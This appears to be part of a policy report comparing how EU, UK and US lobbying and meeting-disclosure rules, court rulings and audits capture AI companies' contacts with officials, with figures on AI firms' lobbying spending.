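Members of the European Parliament publish their scheduled meetings with interest representatives, a practice that Spotlight on Corruption (2026) has cited to the British government as an example to follow. Parliament at first required this only of committee chairs and the members steering a particular law, then extended the duty to all members in 2023, after a corruption scandal involving Qatar. Because the duty covers only scheduled meetings, it leaves out much the same chance encounters as the Commission's rules do. Members don't have to publish minutes, so readers can see the organisation, the date and a subject line, but not the company's position.

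The Council has narrower duties. Its May 2021 decision regulates contacts between interest representatives and the Council's General Secretariat, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts new rules making registration of interest representatives mandatory*. The General Secretariat is the Council's civil service and has no vote. The rules also cover meetings with the ambassador to the EU, or the deputy, of whichever country holds the Council's rotating presidency, according to the Secretariat of the Transparency Register. Other countries' delegations are covered only if their governments volunteer.

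That is a large gap, because national ministers and diplomats negotiate laws in the Council. An AI company that wants a less strict clause in a regulation can lobby an attaché from any of the other 26 countries, and no EU rule requires anyone to record the conversation, though some countries' own lobbying laws might.

Commission expert groups are the nearest EU equivalent of American advisory committees. Under 2016 Commission rules, departments list each group with its subgroups and members in a public register, and post agendas, minutes and members' written contributions. Companies and trade associations must be in the Transparency Register to join a group, and their entries there automatically show their membership. People who sit in a personal capacity are supposed to advise independently of any employer, so they declare their interests, and the Commission publishes these declarations.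 FACA goes further by normally letting the public attend meetings.

These rules apply only to bodies the Commission has set up as expert groups. The Commission also consults companies in less formal ways, such as through the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which a later section discusses.

Commission special advisers work part-time, sometimes unpaid. The Commission publishes their names, mandates and declarations of outside activities. Neither of the December 2024 decisions mentions special advisers, and nobody has to publish an adviser's meetings unless the adviser also holds a cabinet or management post. A Commissioner's talks with an adviser presumably count as internal, even if the adviser also works for a technology company.

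### The UK's register of consultant lobbyists

The British register covers far fewer people. It rests on the Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014, usually called the Lobbying Act. Under the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Guidance on registration and quarterly information returns* (2023), a person or firm must register only if it meets all three of these tests:

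1. It communicates personally with a minister or permanent secretary about legislation, policy, a contract, a grant or any other government function.
2. It does so in the course of a business, for payment, on behalf of a client.
3. It has a registration for value added tax (VAT).

The first test also covers a few other senior posts, among them the Cabinet Secretary and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. It excludes messages to a special adviser, a private secretary or a department in general. The Act allows ministers to add special advisers by secondary legislation, as Spotlight on Corruption points out, but contact with them has not been registrable so far.

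The second test excludes in-house lobbyists, so an AI company's head of policy can lobby ministers every day without registering. But a non-executive director of the same company might have to register, because the registrar doesn't generally regard non-executive directors as employees.

The VAT condition exempts small operators, since businesses below a turnover threshold need not register for the tax. A former minister with one or two modest clients could be exempt. Lobbyists who are legally required to register for VAT but don't are not exempt. Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) calls the condition a problematic loophole and notes that similar registers elsewhere have no such condition, apart from the low income threshold in the US.

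Within those limits the definition is broad, and it covers more chance encounters than the EU's does. A hired lobbyist has lobbied if they raise a client's problem with a minister in a restaurant, by text message or after running into them at a party, even if the minister started the conversation. Offering free services on a client's behalf also counts, which would include a free trial of an AI product. But if the lobbyist drafts a letter that the client sends, and nothing in it shows the lobbyist's involvement, there is nothing to register.

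The registrar also covers secondments, which disclosure rules rarely mention. When a lobbying firm lends an employee to a minister, any lobbying the employee does must be registered only if the firm, rather than the minister, directs the employee's work. A technology company that lends its own engineer is outside the register whoever directs the work, because it is not lobbying for a client.

Every quarter, registered lobbyists in the UK name the clients they lobbied for or were paid to lobby for. They don't have to give the minister's name, the date or the subject. An American LD-2 report is more useful because it at least lists the issues and the agencies.

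### British ministers and senior officials

Most of what the public learns about British ministers' contacts comes from transparency returns. These are required by the UK government's *Ministerial Code*, which the prime minister issues, rather than by statute. Under the code, a private secretary or official should be present whenever a minister discusses government business with outsiders. If such a discussion takes place at a social occasion without an official present, the minister has to report back only its "significant content".

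Departments follow the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025) when they compile the returns. Each entry gives the minister, the date, the organisation and the purpose, but doesn't name the organisation's representative unless they are a senior media figure. The purpose should include the key topics and any specific policy or law they affect, and departments should normally avoid descriptions such as "introductory meeting". Departments have three months after the end of each quarter to publish. A dinner on 1 January can therefore go unpublished until the end of June, whereas the Commission would have to publish it by mid-January.

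The guidance has no fixed definition of a meeting, but video calls count, as do phone calls that replace a formal meeting. In cases of doubt, departments may consider whether the minister and someone outside government discussed official business or policy, and whether the minister used government resources. If a minister walked to a friend's house on a Saturday and spent half an hour discussing export controls, the first factor would favour disclosure and the second would not. Departments have no instructions on how to weigh the two. Still, the British test depends mainly on what people discussed, while the EU's depends on why they met, so the British test is stricter for a social dinner where the conversation moves to policy.

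Several exclusions could remove an AI company from the returns:

- Visits, speeches, receptions and conferences are not automatically meetings. They become meetings if the minister took away views on government business through active engagement, such as an in-depth discussion.
- Meetings at party conferences are usually political, so departments don't normally declare them.
- Meetings about services that a company already supplies under contract stay out, although a talk with the same supplier about broad industry trends should go in.
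- Meetings with government advisory groups, and with a department's own non-executive directors in that role, stay out too.
- Departments leave out meetings that an FOI exemption would protect. The relevant exemptions include national security, commercial interests and the formulation of government policy.

In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2026), the government distinguished between a visit and a meeting when explaining why the prime minister's visit to the data company Palantir was not in the returns.

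Under the exclusion for advisory groups, a minister can meet a government advisory group without any entry, even if AI executives sit on it. If the minister invited the same executives to a roundtable, the department should list their companies, or at least use a collective description if listing them all is impracticable. The contract exclusion may also matter, because AI companies often sell to a government and lobby it in the same period. The policy exemption is potentially the widest, since almost any lobbying meeting concerns a policy that somebody is still formulating. However, the Cabinet Office asks departments to consider whether a careful description would let them declare the meeting anyway.

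The monthly register of ministers' gifts and hospitality, which the code has required since November 2024, can fill some of these gaps. Under the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' Gifts and Hospitality* (2025), the register includes meals, drinks receptions and tickets, but not the tea and sandwiches at an ordinary meeting. Each entry gives the host, the date and, where possible, the value. The Cabinet Office published its *Register of Ministers' Gifts and Hospitality* (2026) for July on 27 August, so these entries appear much sooner than the records of meetings.

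A dinner that is also a meeting needs an entry in both the hospitality register and the later meetings return. If a company's dinner appears only in the register, a reader can infer either that the department considered it social or that someone forgot to list it as a meeting.

Permanent secretaries are responsible for the quality and punctuality of the returns, and ministers for their accuracy. If a minister seems to have broken the code, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards can investigate after notifying the prime minister. The adviser can also require the government to publish the resulting advice, but the prime minister decides whether the minister stays in office.

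Some civil servants must also publish their meetings. The Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials' business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024) requires this of permanent secretaries, directors general, finance and commercial directors, and directors in charge of major government projects. Other directors declare hospitality but not meetings. Officials below that rank declare neither, so a company can talk to a deputy director drafting AI policy, or to a government scientist testing its models, without the conversation being published.

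### Special advisers and direct appointees

Special advisers often understand a minister's thinking better than senior officials do, but they disclose less about their contacts. The Cabinet Office's *Special advisers' gifts and hospitality received, and meetings with Senior Media Figures* (2024) requires advisers to declare the topic of a meeting with a newspaper editor in the same detail as a minister would, but does not require them to disclose anything about a meeting with the head of an AI company.

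If the company buys the adviser dinner, the return lists the date, the host, the word "dinner" and whether the adviser brought a guest, but not the value, which a minister's entry includes. Receptions, seminars and conferences would not normally appear. An adviser who accompanies a minister to the dinner declares the hospitality separately, so the two sets of records can sometimes show who else from government was there.

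Special advisers also declare their private interests to the permanent secretary in confidence. Departments publish the relevant ones once a year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Publication of Relevant Special Adviser Interests* (2025). The Cabinet Office (2026) published the 2025–26 list on 16 July 2026, so an interest declared in April 2025 could have stayed private for 15 months.

Ministers can also appoint an outsider without a competition to advise them, champion a cause or lead a review. Under the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), these roles are normally unpaid and usually last less than 18 months, though they can be extended by up to 18 more. Appointees are not civil servants. They can advise people who hold executive authority but can't exercise it themselves.

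Departments should announce each appointment on a central government web page, with its terms of reference, expected time commitment, duration and any pay. The public then knows that the adviser exists and what the job is, which is more than it knows about many special government employees in the US. A permanent secretary can approve an exception, for instance when the appointee must stay anonymous for national security reasons.

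Appointees declare their interests, and any gifts or hospitality they accept, to the department, which decides whether to publish them. They must step back from matters in which they have a financial interest. This is a condition of the appointment, whereas the American conflict-of-interest statute makes it a matter of criminal law. The guidance does not require appointees' meetings to be logged or published. An investor who advises a minister on AI two days a week could therefore meet AI companies every working day without creating a public record, although an FOI request might turn up emails about the official meetings.

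Some advisers have no formal appointment. The government acknowledges that many people from business and elsewhere help departments informally, often on working groups and task forces, and considers formal relationships with them "unnecessary". Each department decides when such a person needs an appointment. If it decides that an AI executive on a task force doesn't need one, this guidance doesn't require it to publish the executive's name or terms of reference.

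### The same dinner with five officials

Suppose the AI company's chief executive from the opening example has dinner alone with one official, pays for it and again discusses policy for half an hour.

| Official | Must anyone publish the conversation? | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| European Commissioner | Yes, if the dinner counts as a meeting | Date, place, company, subject and minutes, within two weeks |
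| AI Office desk officer | No | Nothing |
| UK minister | Yes, if the department treats it as official | Date, company and purpose, up to six months later; host and value in the hospitality register |
| UK special adviser | No | Date, host and "dinner" |
| Unpaid adviser to a UK minister | No | The appointment; the dinner only if the department decides to publish it |

The company's own filings would add little. In Brussels, its register entry would show which laws it lobbies on and roughly what it spends. In London, it would file nothing. If a hired lobbyist spoke for the company at the minister's dinner, the lobbyist would list the company as a client in their next return but would not name the minister. If the lobbyist did the same at the special adviser's dinner, they would have nothing to report.

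Disclosure also depends on who pays. If the special adviser splits the bill, there is no hospitality to declare and the dinner goes unrecorded. The minister would still have to account for the half-hour spent discussing policy. But the special adviser can repeat the company's argument to the minister the next morning, and neither has to publish that conversation because it takes place inside government.

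## How courts and regulators have applied the rules

The 1946 lobbying law missed so many lobbyists partly because the Supreme Court had narrowed it. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), prosecutors charged a farm group and three individuals with failing to register or report while campaigning for laws that would raise commodity prices. The defendants argued that the law was too vague and violated their First Amendment rights to free speech and to petition the government. The Court upheld the law, five to three, by interpreting it to cover only paid efforts to influence legislation through direct contact with members of Congress.

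The majority in *Harriss* reasoned that members of Congress need to know who is paying to pressure them, and that the law required only "a modicum of information". On that reasoning, Congress could probably require an AI company to report its chief executive's dinners with officials, since the executive is paid and speaks to them directly. Most such dinners go unreported because Congress chose a 20% threshold, which the Constitution did not require. The decision gives less support to requiring reports about an investor who argues the company's case unpaid.

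### When outsiders make a committee

Most of the later American cases are about FACA, and they turn on when outside advice becomes the work of a committee.

*Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) concerned the Justice Department's practice of asking a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, to assess possible federal judges. Two advocacy groups argued that the department "utilized" the committee, which therefore had to open its meetings and records. The Supreme Court accepted that the ordinary meaning of "utilized" might cover this practice, but doubted that Congress had meant it to. On that reading, a president who asked a civil rights organisation about a nomination would turn it into a federal advisory committee. Lower courts then developed the test that the regulations now use, which is whether the government manages or controls the group.

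If several AI developers form their own association, write a testing standard and send it to the Department of Commerce, FACA doesn't apply, even if the department adopts the whole standard. The law probably would apply if the department picked the members and ran the meetings.

In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered whether President Clinton's health care task force qualified for FACA's exemption for all-government committees. The task force consisted of senior officials and Hillary Clinton, who chaired it without holding a government job. The court treated her as an official for this purpose, so the exemption applied. It was more sceptical about the task force's large working group, which included 40 SGEs and some outside consultants. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's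 *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recounts, the appeals court thought FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could make ten private citizens SGEs for two days and then claim the exemption. The appeals court also suggested that a consultant who regularly attended and fully participated should count as a member.

The same court took a narrower view in *In re Cheney* (2005). Vice President Dick Cheney had chaired a group on energy policy whose formal members were all federal officials. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had participated so fully that they were members in practice. The court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or, if the group decides by consensus, a veto. They could attend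 meetings, give presentations and even influence the group without becoming members.

This ruling matters more for AI companies than any other FACA ruling because it lets them attend meetings without triggering the law. A White House group on AI could invite the same chief executive to every session, and FACA would require no notice or minutes as long as only officials decided what to recommend. The same reasoning would apply to a fellow paid by a foundation who drafts the group's papers but has no vote. If a special government employee had a vote, however, the group would lose its exemption.

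The Federal Aviation Administration set up the Drone Advisory Committee with members from drone makers, airlines and technology companies. The full committee met in public, but its subcommittee and task groups did much of the preparation in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sued for the subgroups' records. EPIC lost its claim to these records in 2019 and again on appeal in 2021, because the subgroups advised the parent committee, not the agency directly. The courts' reading of "subgroup" was much the same as the GSA's.

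The 2019 decision also made FACA harder to enforce. It held that the act gives private parties no right to sue, so they need another legal basis for bringing a case, as EPIC did in its next one.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the US should develop AI for national security and defence. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The other members included the heads of Oracle (Safra Catz) and Amazon's cloud business (Andy Jassy), and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. They served as federal employees but kept their outside jobs.

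The commission opened none of its full or working-group meetings to the public in its first year, according to EPIC. It held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others before it issued an interim report in November 2019, and it named only some of the organisations it had consulted. EPIC requested records from the Defense Department in February 2019 and from the commission in September. Neither produced any, and EPIC sued on 27 September.

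In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the first question was whether the commission was an "agency" under FOI law. The government said it wasn't, because it only gave advice and had no independent authority. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled on 3 December 2019 that it was. FOI law covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to create the commission. The same statute expressly exempted another commission, on cyber security, from FOI law.

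McFadden added that it would have been "a much different case" if the commission had been in the White House. Courts have long exempted White House units that only advise the president. A president who wants private advice on AI can therefore put the adviser in the White House, and Congress can exempt a new commission with one sentence.

The government then argued that because the commission was now an agency, it couldn't also be an advisory committee under FACA. Combined with its earlier position, this would have left the commission under neither law. On 1 June 2020 the District Court held that both laws applied. The judge saw no conflict between answering requests for old records and opening new meetings to the public.

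The government also claimed the exemption for committees of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The judge rejected this for two reasons. The commission was temporary, so its members' jobs were too, and the members worked only intermittently, with full meetings every other month and monthly working groups. The second reason could matter for other part-time advisers, because it means putting outside executives on the government payroll for occasional meetings doesn't exempt their committee from FACA.

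EPIC won through mandamus, a court order that compels officials to perform a clear legal duty. The judge dismissed its claims under the usual statute for challenging agencies because the commission was not an agency under that law's narrower definition. The Justice Department has long maintained that bodies with substantial independent authority can't be advisory committees, an argument the government could have raised if the commission had held more power.

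The commission had begun releasing documents in January 2020, and in March the court ordered it to process 800 pages a month. EPIC eventually received thousands of pages. They included:

- the first records from the closed working groups, released in May 2020
- a consultant's presentation that recommended AI tools for screening job applicants
- emails that, in EPIC's view, showed how close Schmidt was to members of Congress
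- the fact that Schmidt's ethics disclosure ran to 38 pages, about three times the usual maximum.

It mattered that both laws applied. After the drone ruling, FACA alone might not have given the public access to the working-group records, but FOI law did because the commission was an agency. However, FOI law did not give the public a right to attend the 200 earlier meetings.

The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, nearly ten months after EPIC sued, and approved recommendations there. It approved its final report in public on 1 March 2021. The public can therefore tell reasonably well who met whom, when and about what at the full meetings in the commission's last eight months. For the earlier period, the public has whatever documents EPIC obtained.

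### FACA cases since 2025

The clearest recent ruling concerns scientists but is also relevant to company experts. Energy Secretary Chris Wright convened five scientists who disputed mainstream climate research, and their Climate Working Group published a report in July 2025. The government argued that FACA didn't apply because the group had met only to "exchange facts or information". Judge William Young rejected this argument in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). He found that the report clearly gave advice on climate policy and was more than a literature review, according to passages of the opinion quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt*.

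An agency might similarly argue that a panel of AI engineers came only to explain how their models work. The ruling suggests that this argument fails once the panel produces a joint paper with recommendations, though it would probably still hold for a technical briefing.

Although the plaintiffs won on the law, the judge refused a preliminary injunction because he found no irreparable injury, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) told the court in its brief on remedies that by January 2026 the Energy Department had conceded breaking FACA. The judge declared the violation on 30 January. Smith (2026) reported in *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* that records released under the judge's orders showed at least 18 secret meetings.

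A suit over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) bears more directly on industry advisers. Elon Musk, who also owned an AI company, led this cost-cutting project in early 2025. That March, the Center for Biological Diversity sued five departments and agencies, arguing that the DOGE teams inside them were advisory committees without the required openness or balance (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior*). In an amended complaint, the group pointed to Musk's control and the potential for private interests to influence the teams' work (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026). These allegations don't settle whether FACA covers an industry figure who directs government staff. The defendants could answer that the teams carried out policy and did not merely advise on it.

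### Visitor records and text messages

FACA doesn't cover one-to-one meetings, so people who want to know about one usually have to request records. In *Judicial Watch v. Secret Service* (2013), the watchdog group Judicial Watch sought about seven months of White House visitor records from 2009. The Secret Service is an agency under FOI law and held the data, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that records of visits to the president's own office were not agency records subject to that law. The court reasoned that otherwise anyone could use the Secret Service to obtain a president's appointment calendar, which Congress had chosen to protect.

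The ruling left records of visits to White House offices that are themselves agencies, such as the budget office, open to FOI requests. Requesters should therefore be able to get the record of an AI executive's appointment with a budget official, but not of one with the president's personal staff. Records of visits to the White House science office, which works on AI policy, are probably open to requests too, since the same court held in 1971 that the office's predecessor was an agency. If an executive sees officials from both kinds of office on one visit, the available records may show only some of those meetings.

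The EU's main case involved text messages. In April 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had exchanged texts with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the EU was negotiating to buy vaccines. A *Times* journalist later requested the texts under the EU's access law. The Commission replied that it held no such documents.

The EU's General Court annulled that refusal on 14 May 2025. Courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says a document doesn't exist, but the newspaper had produced enough evidence to rebut the presumption. The Commission then had to explain credibly why it couldn't find the messages. It hadn't made clear how it had searched, or whether someone had deleted the texts or replaced the phone. It also hadn't plausibly explained why messages about a vaccine purchase contained nothing important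 enough to keep.

The judgment makes it harder for the Commission to treat texts on a phone as outside the access law. If a Commissioner and an AI executive text each other about a clause in the AI Act, it may no longer be enough for the Commission to say that no record exists. But the Court annulled a decision without ordering anyone to publish the texts, and it could not recover any that had been lost. The Commission's rules on publishing meetings don't cover text exchanges, which aren't meetings. Anyone who wants the messages must first learn that they exist, and in this case the newspaper had interviewed both correspondents.

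Going to court over a refusal also takes time and money. Critics of the drafting of the EU's AI code complained to the European Ombudsman, which is cheaper but doesn't lead to a binding judgment.

### The British registrar's inquiries

Two inquiries by the British registrar of consultant lobbyists show how narrowly the Lobbying Act works in practice. Neither found a breach.

The first case concerned the Big Innovation Centre, which provides the secretariat for all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) on AI, blockchain and digital finance. APPGs are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. In May 2023 the *Guardian* reported on an event hosted by the blockchain group, and ten days later the registrar asked the centre about its communications for clients. The centre did not answer fully until 26 September, three weeks after the registrar issued a formal notice demanding information.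 The registrar closed the case in October, according to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2023), based on the centre's written assurances that it didn't communicate with ministers for paying clients and that the groups' parliamentary officers handled all contact with ministers.

That reasoning matters for the AI group because companies help fund it. The group received no public money and relied on sponsorship and membership, according to APPG AI (2023). Its sponsors included Deloitte, Ernst & Young and two law firms, and representatives of its partner organisations sat on an advisory board that helped choose topics. The year's programme included a dinner in Parliament. APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the board included Meta's public policy director for northern Europe, along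 with people from universities and organisations concerned with AI safety.

A company can therefore sit on the board, meet MPs and peers several times a year and help decide what they discuss, and none of this has to go in the lobbying register, because MPs and peers are not covered officials unless they are ministers. An MP from the group who then takes an idea to a minister is not a paid lobbyist. The group does publish the names of its board members and recordings of its evidence sessions, but its published list of outputs has no record of board meetings or dinners. In *Driving digital transformation with APPGs*, the Big Innovation Centre invites industry partners to use the groups to influence regulation and notes that it has "never been listed as a lobbying entity", and the two are compatible under the British definition of lobbying.

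The Hakluyt inquiry concerned a breakfast discussion on 4 April 2022 at the London office of Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm founded by former British intelligence officers. Hakluyt's Varun Chandra, who later became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's business adviser, arranged the discussion with Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary. openDemocracy's *Watchdog probing Starmer aide’s secret lobbying of Tory ministers* reports that ten finance companies attended and that Kwarteng took questions on tax, planning and energy investment. His department's public record listed "breakfast" with Hakluyt as hospitality and mentioned none of the ten companies.

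The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists opened an inquiry in July 2025 after openDemocracy shared its findings. The registrar had to decide whether Hakluyt had communicated with a minister on behalf of paying clients, which Hakluyt denied. The registrar's *Summary of investigation* (2025) cleared the firm on 9 September, citing "substantive and unequivocal written information". It doesn't say whether any of the ten companies was a client, or what information Hakluyt provided. Outsiders are unlikely to find out, because the registrar's office generally won't release papers from its investigations, according to its *Freedom of Information* page.

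The finding covers only whether the Act required registration. It doesn't deal with the department's incomplete record, which is a matter for the minister and the civil service. An intermediary that arranged a similar breakfast for AI companies would be judged by the same test, and would have nothing to register unless it was speaking on behalf of paying clients. openDemocracy reports that Hakluyt introduced Peter Kyle to large American technology companies before the 2024 election. Kyle became technology secretary after the election, but the register did not cover contacts with him while he was an opposition MP.

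Most British inquiries find no unregistered lobbying, including all six whose summaries the registrar published between April and July 2025. Communicate magazine (2024) reported that a professional body for public relations had counted 53 published investigations and only two civil penalties in five years. The most common reason for clearance, in 44% of cases, was that no registrable communication had taken place. VAT status accounted for 20%, and the lack of payment on a third party's behalf for 18%. These figures could mean that most suspected lobbyists comply, but they also show that there are many ways to lobby without being a consultant lobbyist. Among the cases in the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2024) and others like it, one firm was cleared because it had contacted only officials below the top rank. In another case, Lord Hammond, a former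 chancellor, gave assurances that he had made no representations and was in any case an employee of the company concerned.

Another defence is that the lobbying was incidental to a business that mainly does something else. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Consultation on the incidental exception and APPG secretariats March 2022* (2022) described the definition of this exception as complex. Spotlight on Corruption considers the exception a loophole and cites Lord Dannatt, a former head of the army, who relied on it in a 2025 investigation. It could also help a large consultancy that puts an AI client's case to a minister once or twice a year, because lobbying would be a tiny part of its work.

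### How late the rulings come

The British registrar can close an inquiry in two months. American courts often rule on an advisory group after it has given its advice.

| Group | Ruling that decided whether FACA applied | Stage of the group's work |
|---|---|---|
| Health care task force | June 1993 | Task force dissolved the month before |
| Energy policy group | May 2005 | Report published four years earlier |
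| AI commission | June 2020 | Final report nine months away |
| Climate Working Group | September 2025 | Report published two months earlier |

The AI commission is the exception, partly because Congress had set it up to run for a long time and then extended it by a year. If it had finished on the original schedule, in October 2020, the public would have had about three months of open meetings. Courts can sometimes intervene sooner. One case, which included FACA claims, concerned the membership of the federal vaccine committee. The U.S. Department of Justice complained in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Because that committee was a permanent body, it still had work that a court could stop.

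Cases also reach court only when someone knows enough to bring them. EPIC could learn of the AI commission from the statute that created it, and the *New York Times* had interviewed the two people who exchanged the texts. A competitor or campaign group that never hears about a minister's dinner with an AI executive won't request records of it, so it has no refusal to challenge. This helps to explain why these rulings concern named committees with published reports much more often than private gatherings.

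## Audits, counts and interviews on how much the records capture

Lobbying reports show that AI companies spend heavily in Washington. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which uses Bloomberg's figures, puts Meta's lobbying spending in 2025 at $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. The chip designer Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026.

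| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1m | $5.99m |
| Amazon | $4.4m | $4.36m |
| Google | $2.9m | $3.57m |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | nearly $2m |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m |

The first column comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The second comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except Amazon's figure, which comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

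Meta's lobbying spending barely changed over a year, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Spending by the specialist AI companies is growing much faster. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times that in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight.

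These totals depend partly on who adds them up. POGO's figure is 22% higher than its second-quarter total, which must therefore have been about $6.1 million. Stan's figures for the same companies in that quarter add up to about $4.4 million. POGO may also be counting some reports from outside lobbying firms, so its totals don't belong in the same series as those in the table.

None of these figures separates lobbying about AI from lobbying on other subjects. Meta reports one sum for all its lobbying, which also covers children's online safety and privacy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Lobbying firms also report a single sum per client, so that estimate could include money for other subjects.

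Lobbyists are easier to count, because the reports list them next to the issues they worked on. According to Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen found that 3,570 people, 26% of all registered federal lobbyists, reported work on AI in 2025. That was 168% more than in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Moore also gives 6,110 for 2025 without reconciling the two figures. The lower one fits the 26% share better, since 6,110 would be well over 40% of registered lobbyists.

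### What a rising total leaves open

When a company's lobbying total goes up, it is spending more on reported lobbying, but its unreported contact with officials could be rising or falling. An AI company might hire five lobbyists because its chief executive no longer has time to see officials, or because the chief executive's dinners with officials have created more follow-up work than the existing team could handle. The company's reports could look the same in both cases.

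The total includes the cost of executives' lobbying time, but that cost is too small to notice. Doubling the $12,500 from the earlier example would raise a quarterly total the size of Meta's by about 0.2%.

Fortune (2026) reported that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in early 2026, and that their leaders appeared at the White House, including at dinners and a documentary screening. We can't tell from the spending how many dinners there were, or whether lobbyists were replacing the executives or following up on their conversations, though the spending and the appearances may well reflect the same interest in Washington.

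### The audit of people who file

GAO audits LDA reports every year. For the audit it published in June 2026, it randomly sampled 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports that declared at least $5,000 of lobbying over the year to June 2025. Its staff interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents to support their reports.

Lobbyists could produce documents confirming the income or expenses in an estimated 94% of reports, the issue areas in 87%, the individual lobbyists in 80%, and the federal agencies contacted in 81% of the reports that listed any. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for the agencies. The LDA doesn't require lobbyists to keep documents, so a missing one doesn't show that a report was wrong.

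The most common fault GAO found was in disclosing lobbyists' earlier government jobs. About 22% of reports may have left one out, close to the 21% in GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025). These jobs matter for informal access because a former Senate aide, for example, may know whom to call without arranging a meeting.

GAO also found that its audits from 2016 to 2024 had understated compliance by up to 11 percentage points. It had asked for proof of every issue, agency and lobbyist on a form, including some that lobbyists said were not relevant that quarter. Some reports therefore name agencies or people who had no part in that quarter's lobbying.

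Enforcement of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) mostly consists of getting lobbyists to file overdue reports. Congress's officers referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to the US Attorney for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46% of those cases by December 2025. The US Attorney's office reported no civil or criminal action against a lobbyist under the LDA in 2025.

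The statute doesn't require GAO to look for organisations that never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying. If the hypothetical AI company had been in the sample, the auditors would have asked about the policy director's work but would have had no reason to ask about the chief executive's thirteen dinners.

The sample also happened to include no reports filed by or for the largest AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia), though it did include C3.AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and the chip maker Intel. The audit is therefore good evidence that registered lobbyists in general can support what they file, but very weak evidence about AI companies. It provides no evidence about people who never register.

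### Estimates of unregistered lobbying in Washington

The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas tried to count the people GAO doesn't look for. They drew a random sample of names from a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists, and students searched online for each person's current and former jobs. LaPira reports in *Estimating the Size & Nature of the Lobbying Industry in Washington* that about half of those involved in influencing policy had disclosed no lobbying in 2012, or roughly one "shadow lobbyist" for each person who reported.

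LaPira explains in Sunlight Foundation's *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (2013) that the study counted anyone in the private sector whose paid work was to influence public policy, whether or not they met the LDA's definition of a lobbyist. That would include a consultant who plans a campaign but never contacts an official, or a former senator who advises clients for 15% of his working time. The study therefore measures how narrow the legal definition is. It doesn't show that half of Washington's lobbyists were breaking the law, or how many were.

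LaPira also estimated that organisations spent $6.7 billion on lobbying in 2012, compared with the $3.3 billion they disclosed. That is about double, as expected from doubling the number of lobbyists, but the estimate is reasonable only if an unregistered lobbyist costs about as much as a registered one, which the study didn't test. The sample size is also unclear. The summary lists 1,614 people, but the chart has only four bars on a scale that ends at 140, so they can't add up to more than 560.

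The choice of directory is a bigger problem for studying AI companies. It lists people who work in Washington's influence business, many of whom want clients to find them there. It is much less likely to list a chief executive in San Francisco who flies in twice a quarter. The year also matters, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed in 2012.

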